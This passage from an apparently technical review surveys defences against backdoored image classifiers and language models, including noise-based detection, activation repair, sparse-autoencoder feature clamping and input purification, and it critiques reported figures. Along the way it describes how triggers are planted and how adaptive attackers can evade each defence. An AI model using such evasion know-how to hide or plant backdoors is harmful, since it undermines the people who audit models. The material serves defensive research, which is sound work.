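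Hu and colleagues did not test anything of this kind. Random cropping and flipping would be simpler to try first. They helped against ISSBA on CIFAR-10, but the paper does not report results for them on the ImageNet subset.

### Hats, antlers and tennis balls

MCCI relies on the trigger differing from ordinary picture content in a way that a small network learns quickly. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue that every defence needs some assumption of this sort, because without one nothing distinguishes a trigger from a natural feature of the data.

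The claim is supported by examples, not a formal theorem. In one, computer-generated hats were pasted onto cat pictures in ImageNet and the labels were left unchanged. The trained classifier was then more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. Anyone inspecting the training data would see correctly labelled cats in hats.

Even without an attacker, a classifier trained on ordinary ImageNet data tends to predict "tennis ball" when somebody adds a tennis ball to a picture. Earlier researchers similarly found that antlers make CIFAR-10 classifiers more likely to predict "deer".

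Counterfactual inference about an attack can't correct the tennis-ball error. Nobody tampered with the training data, so the attack variable is 0 for every picture, and the counterfactual prediction without an attack is the same as the ordinary, wrong one. There was an attack in the hat example, but the image branch is built to recognise objects like hats, so the indicator branch may well not learn the hat first.

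Khaddaj and colleagues go through existing defences and show that the assumption behind each one also tells an attacker how to beat it:

- Some defences look for poisoned pictures that stand out in the network's internal representations, and fail when the attacker makes them blend in.
- Others assume a small or simple trigger, which a hat is not.
- One recent defence assumes that poisoned examples do not help the network classify clean ones, which is false for some clean-label attacks.
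- Certified defences assume that features shared by many pictures are enough for good accuracy. Because rare features matter too, these defences can guarantee protection only against a small number of poisoned examples if they are to stay accurate.

MCCI came later, but it belongs in the second group because it assumes something about the trigger's form. The smooth trigger can defeat it by violating that assumption.

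The assumption that Khaddaj and colleagues prefer is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Let $g(k)$ be the average output of the model on pictures with a certain feature when the training set contains $k$ other pictures with that feature. (The output here measures how strongly the model favours the label in the dataset.) The strength of the feature is the gain from adding one more:

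$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

A working backdoor has to raise this output from low to high within the number of pictures the attacker poisons, so its strength must be large for some $k$. A stronger feature would make a better trigger.

Under this assumption, they prove that the poisoned pictures are the only solution to a certain optimisation problem. The proof requires the trigger to be sufficiently stronger than any equally common feature. It also requires a simple sum, with one weight for each training picture, to predict the model's output closely enough. Solving the problem exactly takes too long, so they used an approximate search, removed the most suspicious pictures (usually 10% of the training set) and trained a new classifier on the rest. In all eight of their CIFAR-10 settings, the new classifier's accuracy on triggered pictures was between 83% and 85%, within one percentage point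 of its accuracy on clean ones.

The cost is enormous. To estimate the weights, they trained 100,000 networks for each setting, each on a random half of the data.

The assumption also failed at first in one setting where 5% of the data was poisoned. Half the poisoned pictures were enough for the network to learn the trigger fully, so adding another made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. Training on random 30% subsets solved the problem. But Khaddaj and colleagues could diagnose it because they knew which pictures they had poisoned, and a real defender wouldn't have that information.

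### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may not need to find the trigger. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed that an attacker who supplies a finished model can sometimes hide a backdoor so well that detecting it would require breaking standard encryption. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove that a defender can remove even such a backdoor for some simple kinds of data.

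The idea comes from a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x+y$, we can choose a random number $u$, have the program compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then have it add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time ($0.85^3$). Repeating this with many values of $u$ and taking the most common result almost always gives the correct sum, even if we don't know which inputs the program gets wrong.

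The simplest version for machine learning concerns a model $\tilde f$ that predicts a number from $n$ inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the true values lie close to a linear function, and that the inputs are spread uniformly over a convex region. The attacker may choose both the model and the input $x^*$ that the defender wants to classify, and she may have corrupted the model at $x^*$ and everywhere near it. The defender then takes these steps:

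1. She draws two points $x$ and $x'$ on a line that starts at $x^*$, in such a way that each point on its own is uniformly distributed over the region.
2. She obtains the model's predictions at both points and extends the straight line through them back to $x^*$. If the points are at distances $r$ and $r'$ from $x^*$, the estimate is

$$y^* = \frac{r'\,\tilde f(x) - r\,\tilde f(x')}{r'-r}$$

3. She repeats this with new points and takes the median of the estimates.

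The method works because a backdoored model must still be accurate on average, and the defender can check this with a modest number of labelled examples. The attacker can therefore corrupt predictions at only a small share of all points, so most randomly drawn points give uncorrupted predictions. The number of predictions needed does not grow with $n$.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the result is almost certainly close to a "canonical" value that depends on the data and not on which accurate model the attacker supplied. Their definition of security requires the prediction a clean model would make for the unmodified $x^*$, with good accuracy on average, but does not generally guarantee the true label of a particular input. MCCI has the same aim when it keeps the trigger in the input and changes only the sign of an attack.

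Similar results have been proved for polynomials and for some functions of yes/no inputs, including shallow decision trees. For the functions of yes/no inputs, the defender uses the model only to find out which combinations of inputs matter, then estimates each combination's weight from fresh labelled examples.

These results are far from practical for photographs. The linear method divides by $r'-r$, which is small in high dimensions because almost all points lie near the edge of the region. To guarantee an error of at most $\delta$ on an input of $n$ numbers, the model must be accurate to within $\delta/(20n)$ at most points. For a CIFAR-10 picture, $n$ is 3,072, so the model's error at those points would have to be about 61,000 times smaller than $\delta$.

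The yes/no version is just as demanding. For a decision tree of depth 7 over 128 inputs, the theorem requires the suspect model to err on no more than about one input in 590,000. The undefended CIFAR-10 networks in the MCCI experiments misclassify about one clean image in eight.

The assumptions about the data also fit photographs poorly. A picture drawn uniformly from all possible pixel values is noise, and a classifier's output on noise is of little use for predicting its output on a photograph of a cat. Even with a supply of random photographs, the defender would need a rule for inferring one picture's label from the labels of others, just as a linear function's value at one point can be computed from its values at other points on the same line.

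No such method can work for every kind of data. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the labels follow no pattern, a procedure that uses $k$ labelled examples and $q$ predictions from the suspect model does no better than training from scratch on a number of examples proportional to $k+q$. This applies to a defender who sees only the model's predictions. They add that Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu found a similar limit, under cryptographic assumptions, for a defender who can also inspect the model's internals.

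Goldwasser and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. They leave open whether any broader family of distributions common in real data has the structure their approach needs.

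## Correcting a model that is already trained

MCCI requires control of training, so a defender who has only a finished model needs another method. If she sees only the predicted labels, she can try to destroy the trigger before she submits a picture, or use altered copies of the picture to detect it. If she can also read and change the activations between layers, she can try to undo the trigger's effect while the network runs and recover the original label.

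### Adding noise until the label changes

Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *BBCaL*, worked on models that a user can only query, shortly before they published MCCI. Their detector adds more and more random noise to a picture and records when the label changes:

1. Draw a random number for every pixel value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and call the result $\varepsilon$.
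2. Make seven copies of the picture, $x + \alpha_j\varepsilon$, with strengths $\alpha_j$ of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1.2.
3. Submit all seven copies. Starting from the one without noise, count how many in a row get the same label.
4. Accept the picture if the count is between 2 and 5, and reject it otherwise.

(The paper gives thresholds of 1 and 6 and treats counts from 1 to 6 as clean. Read literally, this would accept every picture whose label changes at the first touch of noise, and the method could not detect ISSBA as it does. A count of exactly 1 or 6 must therefore lead to rejection.)

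A clean picture keeps its label under a little noise and loses it at a medium strength. For a fixed trigger $\delta$, the noisy triggered picture is $(x+\delta)+n = (x+n)+\delta$, which is a noisy clean picture with the trigger added. A fixed trigger works on any picture, so the label should stay "ship" even under heavy noise. A per-image trigger $\delta(x)$ fits only $x$, not $x+n$, so the label should change almost at once. The noise strength needed to change the label is therefore medium for clean pictures and either very high or very low for triggered ones.

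Hu and colleagues found this pattern on CIFAR-10. BadNets and Blend still worked under strong noise, while WaNet and ISSBA stopped working with only a little. WaNet applies the same warp to every picture, but it counts as per-image here because the pixel changes depend on the picture.

The argument for fixed triggers does not account for noise on the trigger itself. With a BadNets patch, for example, the network has to recognise a noisy version of the patch. The accompanying proof also has a gap, because it requires the sum of the products of trigger and noise values to be positive, and with Gaussian noise that sum is negative half the time. Support for the method therefore comes from the experiments.

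Detection was measured by AUC, the probability that a random triggered picture is rated more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The average AUC over nine attacks was 0.91 on CIFAR-10 and just over 0.84 on both GTSRB and the ImageNet subset. Detection was weaker when the trigger was a photographic filter (0.77 to 0.80) and fell to 0.76 for a composite attack, which also uses meaningful picture content as its trigger.

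A detector with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, the detector caught every triggered picture, and 85% of the pictures it flagged had a trigger. But half of the test pictures seem to have had triggers, since rival detectors that flagged everything were right 50% of the time. If so, the detector also flagged about 18% of the clean pictures. At that rate, if only one incoming picture in 100 had a trigger, about 95% of the flagged pictures would be clean.

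Hu and colleagues also tested the defence against an attacker who knows about it. The attacker trains the model to give noisy triggered pictures their correct labels, so that noise disables the backdoor and the prediction changes much as a clean one would. They call the detector's performance against this attacker "consistently satisfactory", but tested it only with BadNets on CIFAR-10.

### Is a noisy copy a counterfactual?

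Hu and colleagues call the noisy copies "counterfactual samples", which is correct in a narrow sense. A trained classifier is a fixed function, so running it on a noisy picture shows exactly what it would have output if the picture had been noisy.

The defender wants to know what the classifier would have answered without the attack, which is $Y_{A=0}(u)$ in Pearl's notation. Running the classifier on a noisy copy of the input gives $Y_{I=i+n}(u)$ instead. Adding noise doesn't undo the attack, and when the trigger is fixed, the detector relies on it still working in the noisy copy.

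Their causal graph does not resolve this discrepancy. It has an arrow from the attack to the outcome, as in the graph for poisoned training data. But here the outcome is the finished model's prediction, which the attack can influence only through the pixels. The attack also shaped the weights, but they are the same for clean and triggered pictures. The detector is better described as a stability test inspired by causal reasoning.

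The choice of noise was also practical. Hu and colleagues compared it with covering parts of the picture and with mix-up, which blends in another picture. Mix-up did better against BadNets, with an AUC of 0.98 compared with 0.91 for noise. Against DFST, an attack that gives pictures the look of a sunset, mix-up had an AUC of only 0.57, compared with 0.90 for noise.

The detector rejects a suspicious picture but doesn't replace its label. With per-image triggers, the noisy copies might reveal the correct label. If a little noise disables the trigger but leaves the cat recognisable, the classifier could well change its label to "cat". Hu and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. With a fixed trigger, the noisy copies don't reveal the correct label because the trigger survives the noise.

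### Subtracting the trigger's shift

FIRE, the method of Ahlers and colleagues, changes the hidden numbers and leaves the weights alone. Let $h_\ell(x)$ be the list of numbers after layer $\ell$ and $g_\ell$ the rest of the network, so that $f(x) = g_\ell(h_\ell(x))$. Adding the trigger to picture $x_i$ shifts this list by

$$b_{i,\ell} = h_\ell(T(x_i)) - h_\ell(x_i)$$

If the defender knew the shift for a given picture, she could subtract it and get exactly the list that the clean photograph would have produced. The rest of the network would then return the clean prediction. We can call this list a counterfactual hidden representation. It corresponds to Pearl's version of the question, in which the patch is removed, whereas MCCI's spectrum swap leaves it in place.

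She doesn't know the individual shift, so FIRE relies on the shift being nearly the same for every picture. With $N$ pictures available both with and without the trigger, she averages their shifts and subtracts the result:

$$\hat b_\ell = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \big(h_\ell(T(x_i)) - h_\ell(x_i)\big), \qquad \tilde h = h_\ell(x) - \alpha\,\hat b_\ell$$

The strength $\alpha$ is normally 1. Suppose a layer has only two numbers, and the rest of the network answers "cat" if the first is larger and "ship" if the second is. Three invented pairs give:

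| Picture | Clean | With trigger | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 1) | (4, 7) | (−1, 6) |
| B | (4, 2) | (4, 7) | (0, 5) |
| C | (3, 0) | (1, 7) | (−2, 7) |

The average shift is (−1, 6). A new cat image with the trigger is at (4, 8), which the network would classify as a ship. Subtracting the average shift moves the image to (5, 2), and the network classifies it as a cat.

The earliest point in the network where Ahlers and colleagues tried the subtraction is just after the first convolution, and its effect on the picture there can be stated exactly. Because a convolution is linear, subtracting the average shift at that point is the same as subtracting the average pixel change from the picture. With BadNets, this replaces the patch with the average colours that other pictures have in those nine pixels. With Blend, it removes the overlay and leaves the original at slightly lower contrast,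 mixed with a faint average picture. FIRE thus performs the abduction step of Pearl's procedure, using an average to estimate what the trigger hid.

An average pixel change is of little use against InputAware, an attack in which a neural network draws a different trigger for each picture. The shifts become similar only deeper in the network. The table shows recovery rates on CIFAR-10 for a variant of ResNet-18, with the subtraction at each of five places:

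| Attack | CA (%) | First convolution | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.84 | 91.12 | 91.66 | 91.63 | 91.33 | 78.64 |
| Blend | 93.57 | 92.97 | 90.18 | 78.83 | 67.64 | 50.55 |
| WaNet | 91.19 | 13.33 | 7.30 | 89.69 | 87.42 | 59.96 |
| InputAware | 91.28 | 2.66 | 4.24 | 8.84 | 22.36 | 88.13 |

Ahlers and colleagues conclude that repair works best at the earliest depth where the trigger causes a stable shift, because later layers discard image content that the repair needs. The best depth for a given attack was similar across datasets and networks.

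These figures come from 100 known pairs, and the full test covers 21 combinations of attack, dataset and network. Ahlers and colleagues report that recovered accuracy was within 1% of clean accuracy in over half of the combinations, but their table shows this for only 10 of the 21. Two more were within 1.5 points. The worst result was for InputAware on GTSRB, where recovered accuracy was 84.10% and clean accuracy was 97.51%.

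All of these results use the best of the five places, which a defender can identify only by measuring accuracy on triggered pictures with known labels. The results show how well a single subtraction can work when the defender knows both the trigger and the right layer.

### Repair without knowing the trigger

A defender who doesn't know the trigger has no pairs. For this case, Ahlers and colleagues assume that she has 100 clean pictures and that a separate detector passes her a stream of pictures it considers triggered. She then combines two estimates of the shift:

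$$\hat b_\ell^{\text{diff}} = \hat\mu_\ell^{\text{flagged}} - \hat\mu_\ell^{\text{clean}}, \qquad \hat b_\ell^{\text{aug}} = \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N \big(h_\ell(x_j) - h_\ell(\mathcal A(x_j))\big)$$

In their tests, the two estimates count equally:

$$\hat b_\ell = \tfrac12\big(\hat b_\ell^{\text{diff}} + \hat b_\ell^{\text{aug}}\big)$$

Here $\hat\mu$ is the average hidden list of a group of pictures, the $x_j$ are the $N$ pictures flagged so far, and $\mathcal A$ blurs a picture and alters its colours. The second estimate relies on the observation that these changes tend to weaken a trigger more than they weaken the picture's subject.

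The first estimate is useless for the first flagged picture, because subtracting it moves any such picture to the clean average. Suppose the clean average in the two-number example is (3, 3) and the first picture to arrive is the triggered cat at (4, 8). The difference is (1, 5), and subtracting it gives (3, 3). With one attack, the network happened to assign the target label to the clean average, so FIRE recovered none of the first pictures without the second estimate.

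If the damaged copy of the cat lies at (5, 4), the second estimate is (−1, 4). The combined shift is (0, 4.5), and the repaired list (4, 3.5) gives "cat" by a narrow margin. As more flagged pictures of different classes arrive, their content averages out and the common shift remains. An attacker who targets only stop signs would prevent this, because the estimated shift would then include the difference between stop signs and other signs.

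The defender also can't know which layer is best, so FIRE subtracts at each layer in turn, from first to last, and returns the first label that differs from the original prediction. If no label differs, it keeps the original prediction.

The weakness of this rule is that a changed label need not be a corrected one. The model already labels a triggered picture of a real ship correctly, so any change would make it wrong. The tests don't measure this harm, because they evidently leave out pictures from the target class: one undefended model has an attack success rate of 100% and a recovery rate of 0%. (MCCI's recovery rates apparently include such pictures, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.)

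Averaged over seven attacks, recovery in the stream was as follows:

| Dataset and network | First flagged picture (%) | Tenth flagged picture (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 18 layers | 21.8 | 72.8 |
| GTSRB, 18 layers | 55.6 | 65.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 34 layers | 23.2 | 72.1 |

At the tenth picture, recovery ranged from 42.32% for WaNet on GTSRB to 88.67% for BadNets on CIFAR-10. With known pairs and the best layer, FIRE recovered 96.14% in the same WaNet case, so not knowing the trigger or the layer lowers recovery substantially. More flagged pictures did not always improve recovery. For InputAware on GTSRB, it fell from 71.20% at the first picture to 61.89% at the tenth.

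FIRE took 11 to 27 milliseconds per picture on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, after about 0.2 seconds of preparation. ZIP, a purification method that uses a generative model, took about 1.4 to 1.5 seconds. In all 21 settings, ZIP recovered fewer labels than FIRE did at the tenth picture. About ten clean reference pictures were enough for most attacks.

The method's main weakness is its reliance on the detector that supplies the stream. Average recovery at the tenth picture on CIFAR-10 fell by 1.2 points when 10% of the flagged pictures were clean, and by 4.3 points when 20% were. Ahlers and colleagues don't report how many of those clean pictures lost their correct labels, although the rule for choosing a layer searches for a change in every picture it receives.

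Real streams could be far less pure. If triggers are rare and the false-alarm rate is the one worked out above for BBCaL, about 95% of the flagged pictures would be clean. Ahlers and colleagues suggest a different detector, SCALE-UP, but its average AUC on CIFAR-10 was only 0.70 in the comparison by Hu and colleagues.

Ahlers and colleagues also report no test against an attacker who knows about FIRE, even though they assume the attacker controls the whole training process. Such an attacker could train the model so that the trigger shifts different pictures in different directions, or plant several triggers whose shifts get mixed together in the average. They leave for future work any backdoors that need more than one shift. They mention that training with altered pictures can make a trigger keep working when pictures are altered, which would weaken the second estimate.

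### Clamping features in language models

Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, make a similar correction inside language models. (This is not the Zeng who studied the spectra of triggers.) They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's hidden list $r$ as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Each direction $w_i$ is called a feature, and its activation $z_i$ measures how strongly it is present. One of their autoencoders has 131,000 features.

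To find features that belong to a backdoor, researchers compared a clean and a poisoned model on texts with and without the trigger. They measured how far the target label's score was ahead of the original label's. In one set of tests, on news articles whose poisoned copies had false labels, adding the trigger to the clean model's input changed this lead by at most 0.7 points. Switching to the poisoned model without adding the trigger changed it by at most 2.9 points, and doing both changed it by 15 to 27 points.

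Individual features showed the same pattern. One had an average activation of 14.1 when the poisoned model read triggered text and at most 0.5 in the other three conditions. Another averaged zero when the poisoned model read triggered text and at least 13.0 in the other three conditions. A repair therefore has to restore some features as well as suppress others.

The defence, which they call clamping, does not require the defender to know the trigger or the target label:

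1. Run the suspect model on a small set of clean texts and on the texts that need protection, and record the activations.
2. Score each feature by how far its average differs between the two sets, relative to its normal variation:

$$s_i = \frac{|\mu_i^{\text{protected}} - \mu_i^{\text{clean}}|}{\sigma_i^{\text{clean}} + \epsilon}$$

3. Take the $k$ features with the highest scores, the set $S_k$, and replace their activations with reference values from another model.
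4. Turn the result back into a hidden list and run the rest of the model.

They also add back whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Because the step from features to hidden list is linear, the whole operation amounts to

$$r' = r + \sum_{i \in S_k} (z_i^{\text{ref}} - z_i)\,w_i$$

FIRE also corrects a model's hidden activations, but it adds the same average shift for every image. The correction described here depends on how active the suspicious features are in each text, and it changes the activations only along those features' directions.

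Zeng and colleagues tested clamping on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5. The triggers were a rare word, a phrase or a writing style, and each came with false labels or with correct ones. The reference values came either from the public base model, before any fine-tuning, or from a clean model fine-tuned for the same task. The table shows the highest success rate in any of the 18 settings per dataset:

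| Dataset | No defence (%) | Base model as reference (%) | Clean fine-tuned model as reference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 100 | 10.4 | 6.2 |
| SST-2 | 100 | 15.2 | 11.9 |
| LLM-LAT (safety-related instructions) | 100 | 28.2 | 15.4 |

Clean accuracy was at most 4.1 points below that of an unpoisoned model with the base model as reference, and less than one point below with the fine-tuned reference.

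Zeng and colleagues report no recovery rates, but one can again work them out for SST-2 because it has only two labels and the triggered test texts evidently come from outside the target class. If the model always answers with one of the two labels, clamping with the base model recovered at least 84.8% of the original labels in every SST-2 setting, and more than 91% in all but one.

The best results require a clean model that already performs the task, but a defender who has one can use it and discard the suspect model. The base model is a more realistic reference, though it helps only if the attacker poisoned the fine-tuning and not the base model. The formulas also don't specify which text the reference model takes as input. If that text must not contain the trigger, the defender would have to remove the trigger first.

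Choosing the features also has unstated requirements. For each method, Zeng and colleagues report the lowest success rate they could reach with little loss of accuracy, but a defender can't tune for that without triggered test texts. The scores also depend on how many of the protected texts have a trigger. For the feature that rises to 14.1, the average activation increases by 13.7 if all of them do, but by only 0.14 if one in 100 does, which may not stand out from normal variation. Zeng and colleagues don't report this share for their tests.

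Their account of why defences so often fail on one type of attack needs checking. They conclude that false-label attacks mainly create features in the poisoned model that respond only to the trigger, while clean-label attacks mainly strengthen features the model also uses for ordinary text. For Llama, however, they report that the share of trigger-only features under false-label attacks rises from 49% to 92% when the test for that category is made stricter, which is impossible under the rule they print.

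Zeng and colleagues present clamping as a way to test whether these features cause the backdoor, not as a finished defence. They leave adaptive attacks to future work and warn that an attacker could spread the backdoor over less noticeable features or entangle it with features the model needs.

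## Removing the trigger from the input

A company that only rents a classifier over the internet can still use input purification. The company tries to rebuild the suspicious picture $x$ as it was before the attacker added the trigger, then submits the rebuilt version to the classifier. If $\rho$ is the purification and $f$ the suspect classifier, the answer is $f(\rho(x))$.

Removing the trigger takes the counterfactual question literally. The purifier works back from the triggered picture $T(s)$ to the photograph $s$, which is the abduction step in Pearl's terms. Running the classifier on the result gives the prediction.

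The defender doesn't know which pictures have a trigger, so she has to purify all of them. Any damage to clean pictures lowers the classifier's accuracy on them.

### Moving the trigger a few pixels

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on pictures with a 3-by-3-pixel patch in one corner, then moved the patch in the test pictures. A shift of two or three pixels cut the attack's success rate from 100% to below 50%. Their defence, ShrinkPad, exploits this:

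1. Shrink the picture by a few pixels, for example from 32 by 32 to 28 by 28.
2. Place it at a random position in a black frame of the original size.
3. Submit the result.

With a ResNet-34, a larger version of ResNet-18, shrinking the image by four pixels reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 1.5% for the patch, from 100% to 1.8% for a faint version of it, and from 98.7% to 4.8% for the clean-label attack. Clean accuracy dropped by about three points. Flipping the image left to right worked about as well against both patches but did nothing against the clean-label attack, whose trigger is symmetrical. These tests did not measure recovery.

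*Mask and Restore* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports more mixed results with the same four-pixel setting on CIFAR-10. ShrinkPad recovered 86.9% of the labels when the trigger was a white 3-by-3 patch, but only 28.3% when the patch was coloured. With the coloured patch, 70.1% of the pictures still got the target label.

Some of the difference may come from whether the training pictures were cropped before or after the patch was added. Li, Zhai and colleagues randomly cropped their pictures before adding the patch, so it was always in the same place. In a real attack, the attacker adds the patch before somebody else crops the pictures. Cropping then changes the patch's position, and the network learns to recognise it in several places.

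An attacker can also deliberately train a backdoor to survive changes to the image. When Li, Zhai and colleagues randomly flipped and shrank the poisoned images during training, all three attacks succeeded at least 90.9% of the time despite the ShrinkPad defense.

### Finding the patch and repainting it

A patch trigger covers only a small part of the image, so a defender could repaint only that part. Februus, a defence from 2019, makes a heat map of the regions that contributed most to the predicted label. It cuts out the hottest regions and fills the hole with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a network that has learned to produce realistic images. The heat map requires access to the model's internals, so Februus can't protect a classifier that the defender can only query.

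The method has trouble with clean pictures, because the most influential region is usually the subject itself. Sun and colleagues ran Februus with a newer type of heat map on VGGFace2, a face-recognition dataset, using small icons as triggers. It recovered 89.5% of the original labels but reduced clean accuracy from 95.5% to 65.5%. Even this result overstates the method's performance, because they set the heat-map cut-off separately for each attack, picking whichever value worked best.

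Their own method, BDMAE, needs only the predicted labels. It uses a masked autoencoder, a publicly available network that can restore a picture after somebody hides most of it. The autoencoder divides a picture into 14 by 14 squares, and BDMAE searches for the trigger among these squares:

1. Hide a random 75% of the squares, let the autoencoder repaint them, and ask the suspect model for a label. Do this 25 times, in five rounds of five.
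2. Give each square two scores. The image score is high if the repainted square looks different from the original. The label score is high if hiding the square often goes together with a change of label.
3. Refine each score ten times. Hide a group of high-scoring squares, preferably adjacent ones, and raise their scores if the label changes or lower them if it doesn't.
4. Average the two scores, repaint the squares above a threshold, and classify the result. (BDMAE blends the results of five thresholds.)

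If $m_j$ is 1 for the squares hidden in attempt $j$ and 0 for the others, the label score before refinement is

$$S^{\text{label}} = \frac{1}{25}\sum_{j=1}^{25} m_j \cdot \mathbf 1[\hat y_j \neq \hat y]$$

where $\hat y$ is the label of the original picture and $\hat y_j$ the label after repainting.

The two scores compensate for each other's weaknesses. A single-pixel trigger hardly changes how a square looks, so the image score misses it, but hiding that square changes the label. The label score is worse at finding large or scattered triggers. A patch inside one square disappears in 75% of attempts, but four patches, one in each corner, all disappear in only about 31%, and the model may still predict "ship" if one of them remains.

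The table shows the results for the larger of two autoencoders, averaged over patches and icons of various sizes and colours:

| Dataset | CA, no defence (%) | CA with BDMAE (%) | ARR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3 | 92.7 | 91.1 |
| GTSRB | 98.5 | 98.4 | 96.0 |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 89.5 | 83.9 | 83.7 |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 84.0 | 72.6 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 82.3 | 69.5 | 73.9 |

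BDMAE barely reduces accuracy on small pictures. With 50 or 100 ImageNet classes, it lowers accuracy on clean pictures by 11 to 13 points, and accuracy is higher on triggered pictures than on clean ones. This is probably because a clean picture has no trigger to find, and its label changes when the mask hides the subject, so BDMAE repaints parts of the subject.

With the published settings, the search also requires 47 predictions from the suspect model for each picture: one for the original label, 25 for the maskings, ten refinements for each of the two scores, and one for the final answer. A customer who pays per prediction would pay 47 times as much.

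BDMAE can't remove a trigger that covers the whole image, such as the Hello Kitty overlay. It raises its thresholds until they select at most a quarter of the squares, so at least three quarters of the overlay remain. Sun and colleagues restrict their claims to local triggers, and Ahlers and colleagues left BDMAE out of their comparison because it can't remove triggers that cover the whole image.

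### Rebuilding the whole picture

Diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, can alter every pixel. They learn to remove noise from pictures. To purify a picture $x$, the defender first mixes it with random noise $z$,

$$x_T = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_T}\,z$$

and then has the model remove the noise in $T$ small steps. The factor $\bar\alpha_T$ shrinks from 1 towards 0 as $T$ grows. With enough noise, the trigger disappears, and the model is unlikely to put it back because it learned from ordinary photographs.

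The same formula explains the method's main weakness. Noise covers the cat's whiskers along with the trigger, so adding more noise means the diffusion model has to generate more of the picture itself. Sun and colleagues tested DiffPure, a defense designed for faint adversarial noise, on 500 pictures per dataset. On faces, it changed expressions and features that a face-recognition model depends on. On CIFAR-10, where the triggers were visible patches, the classifier still gave 16% of the triggered pictures the target label.

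Two later methods address backdoors specifically. ZIP (2023) applies a simple transformation to the image to destroy the trigger, then uses a pretrained diffusion model to restore what was lost. SampDetox (2024) adds weak noise to the whole image and stronger noise to suspicious regions, then removes the noise.

Ahlers and colleagues ran both ZIP and ShrinkPad on the backdoored models they used to test FIRE, which allows a comparison under the same conditions. Three of their attacks are new to this report. BPP reduces the number of colours in a picture, FTrojan hides its trigger in the frequency spectrum, and Blind plants the backdoor by tampering with the training code. The table shows recovery rates for the 18-layer networks.

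| Attack | CIFAR-10, ShrinkPad (%) | CIFAR-10, ZIP (%) | GTSRB, ShrinkPad (%) | GTSRB, ZIP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 67.43 | 27.19 | 27.06 | 6.25 |
| Blend | 33.82 | 45.00 | 4.14 | 31.25 |
| Blind | 26.94 | 0.55 | 33.69 | 27.73 |
| BPP | 75.86 | 63.24 | 28.20 | 69.92 |
| FTrojan | 78.89 | 61.02 | 91.73 | 67.58 |
| InputAware | 62.41 | 40.23 | 58.50 | 50.39 |
| WaNet | 65.63 | 33.63 | 41.69 | 31.25 |
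| Average | 58.7 | 38.7 | 40.7 | 40.6 |

(The Blind figures for GTSRB mean little, because that model reached only 57% accuracy on clean pictures.)

ShrinkPad was hundreds of times faster than ZIP, taking only 3 to 5 milliseconds per picture, yet it recovered more labels in 17 of the 21 combinations of attack, dataset and network. ZIP was better against Blend in all three settings, as expected, because moving an overlay by a few pixels leaves most of it recognisable. Neither method came close to the undefended models' accuracy on clean pictures, which was above 90% in every case except Blind.

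### A separate step for each kind of trigger

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *BDFirewall*, argue that no single treatment suits every trigger. A patch replaces a few pixels completely and survives a lot of noise. An overlay mixes with the whole picture. The faint changes made by WaNet or ISSBA don't survive even a little noise, as the BBCaL tests also found. BDFirewall therefore purifies each picture in three stages:

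1. A network marks the pixels that don't fit their surroundings, and another network repaints them.
2. A third network estimates the overlay, and the defender subtracts it from the picture.
3. A diffusion model adds a little noise and removes it in 20 steps.

The defender trains the networks for the first two stages on clean pictures to which she has added her own random patches and overlays. She doesn't need to query the suspect model.

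The second stage resembles the exact abduction for Blend, which subtracts the overlay at its known strength and then restores the contrast. But the formulas as printed would not remove the overlay correctly. They define the training mixture as $(1-w)x + w\Delta$, with a strength $w$ between 0.1 and 0.4, and the network's target output as the overlay $\Delta$. Subtracting all of $\Delta$ from the mixture gives $(1-w)(x-\Delta)$, which is the photograph with a strong negative of the overlay on it. The stage does work in the experiments, so the network probably learns the weakened overlay $w\Delta$ instead.

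Li, Zhu and colleagues compared BDFirewall with ZIP and SampDetox against eleven attacks on CIFAR-10. The table shows seven of these attacks, with the attack success rate before the slash and the recovery rate after it. SIG uses a pattern of faint stripes. The smooth trigger follows a design by Zeng and colleagues, which also inspired the attack that defeated MCCI.

| Attack | ZIP (ASR / ARR, %) | SampDetox (ASR / ARR, %) | BDFirewall (ASR / ARR, %) |
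|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 81.10 / 17.28 | 14.12 / 71.90 | 2.38 / 84.73 |
| LC | 93.33 / 6.17 | 86.50 / 13.10 | 1.42 / 87.28 |
| Blend | 29.30 / 30.70 | 54.34 / 38.10 | 4.01 / 74.69 |
| Smooth trigger | 77.91 / 15.47 | 44.16 / 48.76 | 4.41 / 79.26 |
| SIG | 92.70 / 2.34 | 95.31 / 3.13 | 1.95 / 74.71 |
| ISSBA | 1.42 / 70.30 | 0.92 / 89.40 | 0.93 / 90.72 |
| WaNet | 32.20 / 41.60 | 2.47 / 83.85 | 2.77 / 84.44 |

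Over all eleven attacks, the average recovery rate was 35% for ZIP, 52% for SampDetox and 82% for BDFirewall. Clean accuracy averaged 92.0% without a defence, 77.2% with ZIP, 85.9% with SampDetox and 87.7% with BDFirewall. (The text puts BDFirewall's lead in recovery over the best rival on CIFAR-10 at 45.96 points. The gains in the table of results average 29.4.)

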